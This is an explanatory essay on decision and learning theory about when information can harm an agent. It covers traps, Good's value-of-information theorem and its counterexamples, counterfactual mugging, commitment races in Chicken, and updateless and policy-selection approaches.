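# Traps and information hazards: can an agent learn safely when some observations may harm it?

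## What traps and information hazards are, and why information is normally worth having

In decision theory and learning theory, a trap is a situation that an agent cannot leave and in which nothing it does later can recover the value it could have had. An information hazard, in the narrow sense that concerns the agent itself, is an observation or piece of reasoning that lowers the agent's expected utility when the agent learns it. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.) Both interfere with the ordinary way of learning, which is to try something and see what happens. Decision theorists proved long ago that, under certain conditions, observing before choosing raises expected utility or at worst leaves it unchanged. Much of the difficulty of learning safely comes from situations where one of those conditions fails.

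### A machine with two levers

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example that can illustrate all the basic terms. It can be pictured as a machine with two levers, a and b. Each pull of lever a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine unchanged. A single pull of lever b gives no reward and breaks the machine, after which both levers give 0 forever. A second machine looks the same from the outside, but the levers' roles are swapped, so pulling a breaks it.

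The agent is whoever pulls the levers, and the machine is its environment. The history is everything the agent has done and observed. A policy is a rule that says what to do after every possible history, such as "pull a until it pays 0, then pull b". The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible environments before it observes anything, such as one half for each machine. To update is to replace those probabilities with ones conditional on what the agent has observed or worked out. Here, a single pull takes the agent from one half to certainty about which machine it has. The machine is also a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment whose next state and reward depend only on the current state (working or broken) and the current action.

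Learning theorists score an agent by its regret, which is the reward the best policy for the true environment would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Suppose the agent first pulls the bad lever, which breaks the machine. Over 100 pulls the best policy earns 100 and the agent earns 0, so its regret is 100. Over 1,000 pulls its regret is 1,000. If the bad lever instead gave no reward but left the machine working, the agent would lose 1 on the first pull, switch levers, and have a regret of 1 however long it played. Kosoy defines a trap as a state, like the broken machine, that forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time once the agent reaches it.

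There is a matching test for actions. It multiplies a reward n rounds ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a number just below 1, and multiplies the total by (1 − γ), so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth exactly 1. An action's long-run value is the limit of the best total still attainable after it as γ approaches 1, which gives the distant future more and more weight. Pulling the good lever keeps this long-run value at 1. Pulling the harmless bad lever gives a total of γ, which also approaches 1, so the mistake does not lower the long-run value. Pulling the lever that breaks the machine gives 0. On Kosoy's definition, an action avoids traps if no other available action has a higher long-run value. Even a state that gives a reward of 0.9 in every round forever is therefore a trap if the agent could have had 1.

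In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss irreparable errors, such as a self-driving car's crash, which the car cannot make up for by driving superbly afterwards. They also point out that a scoring rule can easily hide such errors. Some learning theorists compare the agent with the best policy only from the states the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent that has broken a machine does perfectly afterwards, because no policy could get more out of the broken machine, so the comparison has to run from the start to count the damage.

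On the two-lever machine, an agent with even odds can expect 50 from its 100 pulls, whichever lever it settles on. Pulling a lever would reveal which machine it has, but may also break it. Kosoy notes that no algorithm can guarantee to avoid traps in every environment. Now suppose a card on the back truthfully names the bad lever, and the agent can read it without using a pull or risking the machine. An agent that reads the card can expect 100, so the information is worth 50. If it learns the same fact by pulling a lever, it may lose everything.

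### Four ways an observation can punish

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term more broadly, for risks from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. That definition includes harm to anyone, whereas the hazards that matter to a learner are those that harm the learner itself, by its own standards.

Information is a hazard when the agent, judging beforehand, rates learning it as worse than going without it. Bad news is not a hazard in itself. A patient who tests positive expects a worse life than she did that morning, but she already had the illness, and now she can treat it. Learning can be worse than going without in four ways.

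1. Gathering the information requires an irreversible act. A pull of the lever is one case. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, takes a comic one from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and knows that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago.
2. Others exploit the fact that the agent will respond to the information. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly watches the oncoming car, ready to swerve, invites the other driver to keep straight on; in the counterfactual mugging, a stranger pays out when a coin lands tails, but only to agents who would have handed over money on seeing heads.
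3. Someone punishes the mere knowing. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has a reliable predictor who fills two boxes according to whether she expects the agent to look out of the window and check for rain. An agent that looks ends up with $1 and an agent that does not ends up with $2, and the weather has nothing to do with it.
4. The information corrupts the agent's beliefs or its reasoning. Skyrms's case is Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous.

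An irreversible test that harms the agent is an exploration trap, meaning a trap the agent enters by acting to find something out. An information trap is information that harms the agent once its decisions depend on it, even if gathering it did no harm. Exploited responses and corrupted reasoning are both information traps, because the harm depends on what the agent does next or what others expect it to do next. Ulysses avoids harm from the song by making sure he cannot act on it if he hears it. Punished knowledge fits neither term well. The agent is penalized for learning something, whatever it does with that knowledge, so this is an exploration trap only if the agent can never recover from the penalty.

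### Why free information never hurts on average

However, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact and many others. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, so it is unclear why anyone should bet on the second.

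Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe option pays 6. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so an agent that has to choose now takes the safe option and gets 6. If the agent can first find out, at no cost, what the gamble will pay, it takes the gamble when the payoff is 10 and the safe option when it is 0. Its expected payoff is then half of 10 plus half of 6, which is 8.

The general proof is hardly longer. Let k stand for the possible results of the observation, p(k) for the agent's probability of each result, and v(a, k) for the expected utility of act a given that result. Today's expected utility of an act is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each result. An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every result, so its prospects are worth

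maxₐ Σₖ p(k) · v(a, k).

An agent that looks first may pick a different act after each result, and its prospects are worth

Σₖ p(k) · maxₐ v(a, k).

The best act today, a\*, is still available after any result, so the best act given that result is at least as good as a\*. Averaging these comparisons with weights p(k) shows that the expected value of choosing after the observation is at least that of choosing now. The two are equal only when a single act is best after every result that could occur, in which case the observation would never change the agent's choice.

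Ahmed and Salow give a more familiar version in *Don't Look Now*. A government that can set a separate tax regime for each American state cannot do worse, by its own measure of total income, than one that must set a single regime for all of them, because it can still choose the same regime everywhere.

Information can be worth having even when it is imperfect. Suppose a tipster forecasts the gamble and is right 80 per cent of the time. After a good forecast the gamble is worth 8, so the agent takes it. After a bad one it is worth 2, so the agent keeps the 6. On average the agent gets 7. If the tipster is right only 60 per cent of the time, the gamble is worth exactly 6 after a good forecast, so the tip neither raises nor lowers the agent's average. The theorem does not guarantee that looking will turn out well every time. One time in ten, the agent follows the better tipster's good forecast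 and gets 0, when it would have had 6 without the tip.

The same result can be shown on a graph, an idea that goes back to a note Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), published long after his death. The graph plots the value of the best choice against the probability that the gamble pays. The line is flat at 6 until the probability reaches 0.6, then climbs to 10, so it bends upwards. An observation splits the agent's current probability of 0.5 into two possible later ones that average 0.5. With perfect information these are 0 and 1, where the values are 6 and 10, which average 8. With the better tipster they are 0.2 and 0.8, where the values are 6 and 8, which average 7. Because the line bends upwards, spreading the probabilities out around the same average never lowers the average value.

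Ramsey's picture makes it easier to see that the argument needs few assumptions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to observations that leave the agent unsure what it saw. Skyrms goes further and doesn't describe the observation, which could be a glimpse in bad light or an hour of thinking that ends in a new idea. His one requirement, which he calls condition M, is that the agent's current probability for a claim, supposing that its later probability for the claim will be x, is x. This means that the agent trusts the change of mind it is about to undergo.

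### The conditions, and what breaks them

The theorem requires observation to be free, and Ahmed and Salow specify that this means no loss of money, time or opportunity. An exploration trap is an extreme case of lost opportunity. After pulling the wrong lever, the agent knows which one it should have chosen but can no longer choose it. The theorem doesn't apply to Costello's match for the same reason, since the proof compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options. Skyrms adds a case in which each observation is free and another is always available, so an agent that takes every one never acts. The theorem covers a single observation followed by a decision, so it doesn't show that a policy of always observing is free.

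Payoffs must also not depend on whether the agent is informed. This condition can fail even without an adversary. For example, learning who the villain is spoils a crime novel for someone choosing between it and a biography. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* says roughly that, in the same circumstances, an act must be as likely to yield a given amount of good if the agent has learned something as if it has not.

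Punishing an agent for knowing something breaks this condition directly, but a small punishment doesn't make the information a hazard. In the example with 10, 0 and 6, finding out is worth 2. An agent fined 1 for knowing should still look, but an agent fined 3 should not, because it would average 5 instead of the 6 it gets without looking.

The same condition also fails, less directly, when someone exploits how the agent responds to information. If the safe option pays only 4, an ignorant agent takes the gamble and expects 5, and perfect information would raise that to 7. But suppose the gamble has an owner who pays the winnings himself and can tell who has looked. He turns informed players away because they would play only when the gamble pays 10, so they are left with 4. He would have no reason to refuse an informed agent that could show him it would play regardless of what it had seen.

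The last condition is that the agent updates correctly, then takes the act that its new beliefs rate best, and knows in advance that it will do both. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain, which will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. If this prisoner faces the original choice and looks first, he will take the gamble when it pays 0 and the safe 6 when the gamble would have paid 10. His expected payoff is therefore 3, half of what he could get by taking the safe option without looking, even though the information is accurate and free. Ulysses also fails condition M: even supposing that he will come to think the rocks almost certainly harmless, he does not now think they are.

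An agent that reasons soundly can still lose by looking. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with sixty positions, no markings and a single hand, which the agent can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells the agent that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent now thinks "even" twice as likely as "odd", although the hand is at an odd position. A glance misleads the agent in this way wherever the hand is. If the agent can buy a bet on "even" and a bet on "odd", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, it buys neither without looking but always buys the losing one after looking. This can happen because the possible observations overlap, so the agent cannot tell exactly which one it has received, while Good's proof needs results that exclude one another. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can really work like this. The sure loss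 also requires the agent to give each neighbouring position a probability above one quarter, so it disappears if the agent favours the middle position strongly enough. Ahmed and Salow claim only that nobody can rule the case out in advance, which seems right and is enough to stop the theorem from being a platitude.

Wheeler states the usual Bayesian reply to such examples, which is that purported exceptions to the rule involve a hidden cost of learning and so are not exceptions. Once that cost is made explicit, the agent can weigh it against the benefit. This describes broken machines and fines fairly well. It fits the prisoner with the worm less well, because his loss comes from a bad decision he makes some time after looking, though that loss could still be counted as a cost. Either way, an agent can only subtract a cost it has thought of. If its prior gives no weight to machines that break,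 it will conclude that a trial pull costs at most a single payment, and by Good's reasoning it should pull.

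## Thought experiments in which learning costs the agent

An agent can foresee a fine for looking. Information can also do harm through the way other people respond to it, even when everyone involved means well, and this harm is easier to miss.

### A forecast that destroys insurance

Ann farms a hillside and Ben farms the valley below. In a wet year, Ben's fields flood and Ann harvests 100 sacks of corn. In a dry year, Ann's crop withers and Ben harvests 100 sacks. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer values a harvest at the square root of the number of sacks, a standard way to model risk aversion. A harvest of 100 sacks is then worth 10 and no harvest is worth 0, so a farmer who doesn't share has an expected value of 5. If they agree in advance to split whatever grows, each gets 50 sacks every year, which is worth 7.07.

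Now suppose a forecaster announces the year's weather before they sign. If the year will be wet, Ann knows that she will have 100 sacks and has no reason to share them. If it will be dry, the same is true of Ben. Either way they don't sign, so before the announcement each farmer's prospects are again worth only 5. Each would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks that sharing would guarantee to keep the forecaster quiet, since 25 sacks for certain are also worth 5.

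Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) argued that risk-averse people who own different things would pay an informed outsider to say nothing until they had traded. Good's theorem fails here because the best act before the observation is no longer available after it. Ann and Ben's best act is to sign, but both must agree, and after the forecast one of them always refuses.

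The effect is fairly fragile. The forecast does the farmers no harm if they sign their insurance contract before it comes out, which Hirshleifer thought the more reasonable order. An earlier forecast can also make up for the lost insurance if it changes what people produce. If the farmer facing a bad year learns of it in time to plant a hardier crop, and that crop yields more than about 17 sacks, both farmers do better with the forecast and no insurance than with insurance and no forecast.

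The harm also depends on people owning different things. In Hirshleifer's main numerical example, everyone holds the same claims to future corn, so nobody has a reason to trade, and a public forecast leaves each person's expected utility at 9.537. If one person hears the forecast privately, his expected utility rises to 10.210, because he can sell the claims he knows to be worthless at the old price. Good's theorem applies to this private case because one trader in a large market can learn something without changing the offers open to him.

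### Counterfactual mugging

In the counterfactual mugging, a stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent knows the rules and will play only once.

An agent that can bind itself before the toss should commit to paying $100 on heads. It loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 half the time, so the commitment is worth $450 on average. If the agent instead sees the coin before it chooses, then on heads it can either keep its $100 or give it away for nothing in return. An updateful agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, keeps the money. The stranger foresees this and pays nothing on tails, so seeing the coin first lowers the agent's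 expected gain from $450 to $0. An updateless agent, which follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior whatever it later observes, pays on heads and still expects to gain $450.

Good's proof relies on choosing the best act for each observation separately, which works only if what the agent gets after tails doesn't depend on what it would do after heads. Here, keeping the $100 is the best act if we consider heads alone, but an agent that would keep it doesn't get the $1,000 after tails. Unlike Ulysses listening to the sirens, the agent has sound beliefs throughout, and it correctly believes the coin landed heads when it sees heads.

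The stranger can also be fallible. If she predicts correctly with probability q, an agent that pays expects 500q − 50 dollars and an agent that refuses expects 500(1 − q). Paying is the better policy if she is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

There is a serious case for refusing. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent knows the $1,000 is not coming, and paying makes it $100 poorer with nothing in return. Someone who takes that view can still agree that it would have been worth up to $450 to the agent to be bound beforehand. Even an updateful agent will pay on heads if it has already posted a bond of more than $100 that it forfeits by refusing. The harm therefore falls on updateful agents that had no chance to commit before meeting the stranger.

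### The same game on a digit of pi

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge, such as a weather forecast, which would become known in time anyway, from discovery, which someone has to find. One of his examples of discovery was the millionth digit of pi. The mugging can be based on such a digit. Before explaining the game, the stranger asks the agent to name a large number at random, say a trillion, so that she can't choose a digit that suits her. If the trillionth digit of pi is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she pays the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid her had the digit been even.

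An agent that hasn't worked out the digit assigns probability 1/2 to its being odd, so committing to pay is again worth $450. An updateful agent that works out the digit first will refuse to pay if it is even, so a stranger who can predict this will pay the agent nothing if the digit is odd. The agent therefore loses the $450 by doing arithmetic, without receiving any outside information.

Skyrms's version of the theorem covers learning by thinking as well as by observation. It fails here at the same step as Good's proof did in the coin example, because the agent's payoff if the digit is odd depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even.

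Using a digit of pi instead of a coin makes the story harder to interpret, because the digit could not have been different. When a coin lands tails, the stranger predicts what the agent would have done if it had landed heads. When the digit is odd, she has to predict what the agent would do if it were convinced that the digit was even, which is mathematically false. She might run a copy of the agent and give it the wrong digit, but this works only if the copy doesn't check the digit.

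The hazard is also harder to avoid, because an agent can decline to look at a coin but may come across a digit in the middle of an unrelated calculation. It may also have good reasons to want the digit. Suppose a quiz will pay $1,000 to anyone who says correctly whether the digit is odd or even. A guess earns $500 on average, so computing the digit gains the agent $500 at the quiz but loses it $450 with the stranger. An agent that foresaw both games could commit to paying the stranger, then compute the digit for the quiz, and lose nothing. But an agent usually doesn't know which games are coming, so it can't make all of these commitments in advance.

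### Chicken

Unlike coins and digits, other agents react to the agent. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the driver's own payoff first.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | −8, −8 |

If neither driver can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 0.9. Against such an opponent, swerving yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average and going straight yields 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.8, so neither driver gains by changing strategy.

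Now suppose one driver can see the other's move before choosing, and the other driver knows this. If the other car keeps coming, the watching driver's best response is to swerve. The other driver therefore keeps going and gets 4, while the watcher gets 1, which is 1.8 less than without the view.

Good's proof assumes that each observation is equally likely whether or not the agent is going to use it. Chicken violates this assumption, because the other driver swerves with probability 0.9 when neither driver can see the other's choice, but never swerves when they know the agent can see theirs. Seeing the choice in secret would do the agent no harm, since the other driver would still swerve with probability 0.9 and the agent, making the best reply each time, would average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.

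The watcher would do better with a reputation for going straight whatever the other driver does. A driver gets 4 by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the opponent is watching and can still swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, both get −8.

### Why agents might race to commit

Suppose an agent expects that if it waits, the other agent will commit to going straight. Waiting is then worth 1. Committing now is worth 4 if the other agent has not committed and −8 if it has. If p is the probability that it already has, committing is worth 4 − 12p, which is better than waiting when p is below 1/4. Early on, p is small. If it is 1/20, for example, committing is worth 3.4.

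The agent therefore wants to commit while the other probably hasn't yet, and the other has the same reason to hurry, which makes this a commitment race. If both agents put p at one in twenty and commit at the same moment, they will crash, even though each chose the best action according to its own beliefs.

An agent in this race can also benefit from staying ignorant. If it learns that the other has committed, it can do no better than swerve and take 1, so it has a reason to commit before it can find out. Even without observing anything, it may conclude that the other will go straight by thinking hard about the other's incentives or roughly simulating the other. An opponent that can predict this reasoning can exploit it just as it would exploit an observation. The agent may then prefer to commit after a few seconds' thought, when its model of the other is least accurate.

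An agent can discourage bullying without racing to commit first. When it faces an opponent that has committed to going straight, it could go straight too with a small probability r. The opponent's expected payoff is then 4 − 12r, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual swerving if r is above 1/12. At that threshold, carrying out the threat lowers the agent's own average payoff against such an opponent from 1 to about 0.25. The threat also works only on an opponent that learns of it before committing, and an opponent in a race is trying not to learn things. Decision theorists disagree about whether more capable agents would escape such races. Better reasoning helps agents find agreements, but it also helps them exploit each other.

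### When information helps all the players and when it hurts them

Chicken has several equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone), so whether the view harms the watcher depends on how the drivers would have played without it. If the watcher would have swerved and the other driver would have gone straight anyway, the view does no harm. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a case from economics without this ambiguity. Two firms make the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production is free. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to make 3 and earn 9. The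 follower would like to threaten to make 4 units whatever it sees, but once the leader has made 6, carrying out the threat would earn the follower 8 instead of 9.

In these examples somebody gains from the other's knowledge, but information can also hurt everyone. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game that it credits to Bassan and co-authors. Two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

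The players would agree to leave the card face down, but the agreement would be hard to keep. If only the second player looks, and does so openly, she can expect $4 and leaves the first player with $1. The first player would then rather look too, which brings them back to $2 each.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, call it well known that common knowledge can make all players worse off, citing Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*. Kamien and colleagues study a "maven", an informed outsider who decides what to tell the players. To measure how far he can manipulate the game, they define the set of outcomes that he can make its only equilibrium by choosing what to reveal. In the card game, an outsider who could turn the card over could charge each player up to a dollar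 to leave it unturned.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, found a condition under which everyone benefits from more information. If the better-informed game has a single outcome that is best for every player, that outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with poorer information gives anyone more. Games in which all players share the same payoff meet the condition. The theorem shows only that this equilibrium exists, so the players could still settle on a worse one.

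They also proved a kind of converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, there is some game with those payoffs in which a player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. This doesn't mean that information is harmful in every game with conflicting interests.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* also finds that each player gains from knowing more. The reason is similar to Good's, since a player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, and can still use it after learning something new. The danger is greatest when the players' interests partly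 overlap, as in Chicken, where the drivers want different outcomes but both want to avoid a crash.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual analysis compares two different games. When one firm learns the other's output and the other knows this, both firms' information has changed. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game and proves that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot end up worse off at equilibrium. The result applies to a driver in Chicken who looks secretly, but it does not help one who cannot hide that he is looking.

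Emmons and colleagues point out that the theorem by Bassan and colleagues covers only games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. They study longer games between a person and an AI assistant with the same goal, and prove that the best assistant must sometimes take an action that shows the person less, because she can learn from its choice something that only the assistant knows. If they judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of its single actions, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant does not interfere with what the person observes.

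### How common such cases are

One counterexample refutes the claim that free information never hurts. But it provides very little evidence about how often an agent will meet a harmful case, because whoever invents the example also chooses the payoffs and decides who can predict whom. Information can help or hurt even within a single model. In *The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly*, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) give conditions under which public information has positive value in a market with two competing firms, and others under which its value is negative.

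In the most general result, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that practically every game can have a negative marginal value of information, meaning that some small change gives a player more information but lower expected utility. They introduce their method with an analogy that helps explain why. A shopper who swaps cheese for a larger weight of potatoes can make a basket heavier but less valuable. Similarly, a change to a signal can increase the total information it carries while making it less useful to the player. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows only that such changes exist when the allowed changes are unrestricted, not how many of the changes a player actually meets are of this kind.

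An agent deciding whether to learn something has to estimate for itself the odds that knowing it will hurt or help. Suppose an updateful agent thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that someone will mug it over the trillionth digit of pi, and a one in a hundred chance that a quiz will offer $100 for knowing whether the digit is odd or even. Knowing the digit then costs the agent 45 cents on average and earns it 50 cents, so it should calculate the digit. If it thought the mugging was twice as likely, it should not. Commitment races seem more likely than muggings, because bargaining is common and bargainers try to predict each other, but the thought experiments don't include a probability for either.

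## Whether an agent can learn everything and ignore what would harm it

That sum assumes that an agent which knows the digit will act on it. An obvious reply is that the agent could calculate the digit, use it at the quiz, and still hand the stranger her $100 as if it did not know the digit. An informed agent can still do whatever it would have done in ignorance, so information should never hurt it.

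The reply works in Chicken. The driver who could see the other got only 1, against 2.8 when neither could see. Suppose he decides in advance to swerve with probability 0.9 whatever he sees, and the other driver knows this. The other driver then faces the same odds as before and expects 2.8 from either choice. The old equilibrium is possible again, so being able to see need not lower the first driver's payoff.

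### Why a policy cannot lose by having more to go on

The general argument is short. Let V(π) be the expected utility, by the agent's prior, of following policy π, including whatever other people do because they predict π. An agent that observes nothing can only follow policies that do the same thing in every case. An agent that observes something can follow any of those, and many others besides. The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so

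max V(π) over all policies ≥ max V(π) over policies that ignore the observation.

Unlike Good's proof, this argument compares whole policies, so the counterfactual mugging does not break it.

Defenders of updateless agents therefore deny that such an agent fears information. They say that learning something means reacting to it as one's past self would have wanted in that situation. An updateless agent can press a red button when it sees a red light and a blue button when it sees a blue one. When the coin lands heads, the agent knows this, but it pays anyway because it rejects the assumption that the right act is the one that does best in the branch it is in.

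They allow one exception, where another agent punishes the agent simply for having learned. The inequality requires V(π) to be the same whether or not the agent looked before following π. The predictor who leaves less for agents that check for rain violates this requirement, and no rule about what to do on seeing rain will recover the missing dollar. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* draws the same boundary, counting a problem as fair to an updateless agent when the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation it might receive. A fine for looking does not meet this condition because it depends on whether the agent looked.

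The same defenders play the exception down, arguing that a punisher of this kind must give up something of its own to inflict the penalty. That seems too quick, because the owner who turned informed players away from his gamble did so to protect himself. An updateless agent might look and still be willing to play. But a policy protects an agent only from people who can tell what the policy is, so if the owner can see that the agent looked and can't see its policy, he will turn it away too.

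### Flags, sandboxes and a warning sign

The simplest of several ways to build the reply into software is to attach a flag to a fact that means "ignore this here". An agent could flag the trillionth digit of pi for its dealings with the stranger and leave it unflagged for the quiz.

Another design puts the thinking in a sandbox, a separate program that returns only facts that are true and useful in the present situation. If a line of thought produces nothing the agent can safely use, the sandbox returns nothing, and the agent moves on without asking why. But the agent can learn from getting no answer. If the sandbox passes on the digit only when it is odd, an agent that receives nothing can infer that the digit is even, and telling it not to ask why again requires it to ignore something. The filter is also hard to choose. A ban on certain words is easy to predict but blocks the wrong things.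 A full copy of the agent's reasoning might filter well, but an opponent could exploit that reasoning in the filter just as it could in the agent.

A third proposal treats a negative value of information as a sign of a faulty policy. When an updateful agent calculates that seeing the stranger's coin would cost it $450, it can trace the loss to the branch where it sees heads and keeps its money. It can then try to bind itself to pay in that branch. This is the most useful of the designs because it identifies a specific mistake to correct. But it gives the wrong diagnosis when someone punishes knowledge itself. The agent that checks for rain loses a dollar even though it doesn't act badly in any branch, so there is nothing to correct.

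### The regress

Ignoring a fact is easy for software once it knows which fact to ignore. The trouble is how it decides.

Suppose an agent plans to learn everything first and decide afterwards what to ignore. Once it has seen heads, it considers whether to use that fact. Given its current beliefs, it will prefer to use the fact and keep the $100. The stranger can predict this, so the agent has lost the benefit of ignoring the coin before it decides whether to ignore it.

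To avoid this, the agent needs a sorting rule that does not depend on how the coin lands. But it could have written such a rule before the toss, and an agent that follows a rule chosen before the toss, whatever it later sees, is updateless. The agent could instead use some facts to sort the others, but the same question then comes up about the facts it uses.

An agent with a fixed rule can still use information in any way the rule provides for, as the red and blue buttons show. The conclusion of one version of this argument, that such an agent is not using the information at all, therefore goes too far. However, the agent can't use the information to decide whether the rule was a good one, so it has to decide beforehand which of its future acts it should allow to depend on which facts.

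With three facts to learn, an agent can commit to ignoring any of eight sets of them, from none to all three. With ten facts, there are 1,024 sets. These options can't all be ranked from less informed to more informed, because an agent that ignores only the first fact and one that ignores only the second each know something the other doesn't. A real agent can't list the facts in advance, so it has to adopt a program that sorts them as they arrive. It knows how the program will treat some facts and has to guess about the rest, and studying the program more closely is also learning.

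### Facts that are safe to use

Some facts do not require this guesswork. *Doubts about Updatelessness* shows which ones with a variation on the mugging. The stranger bets on a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, she pays the agent $2, but only if the agent would have given her $1 had it been 0. The agent may also look at a clue, a second bit that has a 75% chance of matching the first.

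An agent that ignores the clue and always pays expects to gain 50 cents. An agent that peeks and pays only if the clue is 1 expects $1.25 when the clue is 1 and nothing when it is 0, for an average of 62.5 cents. Peeking helps because the stranger keeps the clue fixed when she asks what the agent would have done had the main bit been 0. If she imagined the clue as 0 too, the peeking agent would never receive the $2, but would still pay $1 in the one case in eight where the main bit is 0 and the clue is 1. It would lose 12.5 cents on average, and would have done better to choose its policy without the clue.

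So an agent should update on everything that others will hold fixed when they ask what it would have done, and choose a policy for the rest. This improves on ignoring information wholesale, but the agent must know what they hold fixed, and with mathematics there may be no clear answer. The stranger has to alter the agent's calculation of a digit of pi to imagine that the digit is odd when it is really even. Suppose one agent computes the digit in a standard way that she can alter, and another uses an obscure method that she overlooks. She may then reward one and not the other, although both would act alike in every real situation. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this an unfair problem. It is close to punished knowledge, since the payoff depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does.

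### Letting an ignorant stage choose

The most developed attempt to handle mathematical facts is *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it computes. The inductor works like a betting market in which programs trade shares in statements and the prices serve as probabilities. By definition, no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

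The agent has n steps before it must act. It first runs the inductor for a much shorter time, f(n), and uses the resulting probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later state as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor up to step n and takes the action the chosen program returns.

Suppose the early stage gets a minute and the late stage a year. A minute is too short to find the trillionth digit of pi, so the early stage treats even and odd as equally likely and chooses to pay the stranger. A year later the agent knows that the digit is even and pays anyway. For the quiz, the early stage would choose the policy of giving whatever answer the late stage finds. Consistent with the natural reply, the agent has learned the digit, used it in the quiz, where it helps, and ignored it when dealing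 with the stranger, where it would hurt.

The method also helps in a case where thinking more makes an agent worse off. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box and leave another containing $100. The agent computes much faster than she does and can work out exactly what she has done, so it treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. She expects this and leaves the closed box empty. If the agent's early stage is short enough for her to reproduce, that stage can choose to take one box, she can work out that it will, and the agent gets the $1 million.

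All this depends on the length of the early stage. If the stranger bets on a digit that takes ten seconds to compute, an agent with a one-minute early stage will have computed it before choosing a policy, and will choose to refuse when the digit is even. The agent could shorten the stage to one second. But an inductor's early prices may be nonsense, and a stage too short to compute the digit may also be too short to form sensible beliefs about strangers, bets or predictions. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), a follow-up by the same author on updateless decision theory (UDT), notes that the theory of logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after short runs. The agent would at least need to recognise during the early stage how bad its beliefs are, so that it could choose to leave most decisions until later. *Policy Selection Solves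 Most Problems* calls the method "just a dirty trick", with no principled way to choose f.

The agent could use more stages. A one-second stage could decide how much say to give a one-minute stage, which would decide how to use the result of a year's thought. This would protect the agent from bets on the ten-second digit, but only if the one-second stage restricts what the one-minute stage may do. Otherwise the one-minute stage will refuse to pay, as before. Any such restrictions would be based on only one second's thought. *Predictable Exploration*, which sets out an earlier version of the scheme, considers a longer chain of such stages and leaves open which is the earliest that can be trusted with any power. There may be no good answer, because the computation that gives an agent sensible beliefs about bets may also give it the digit.

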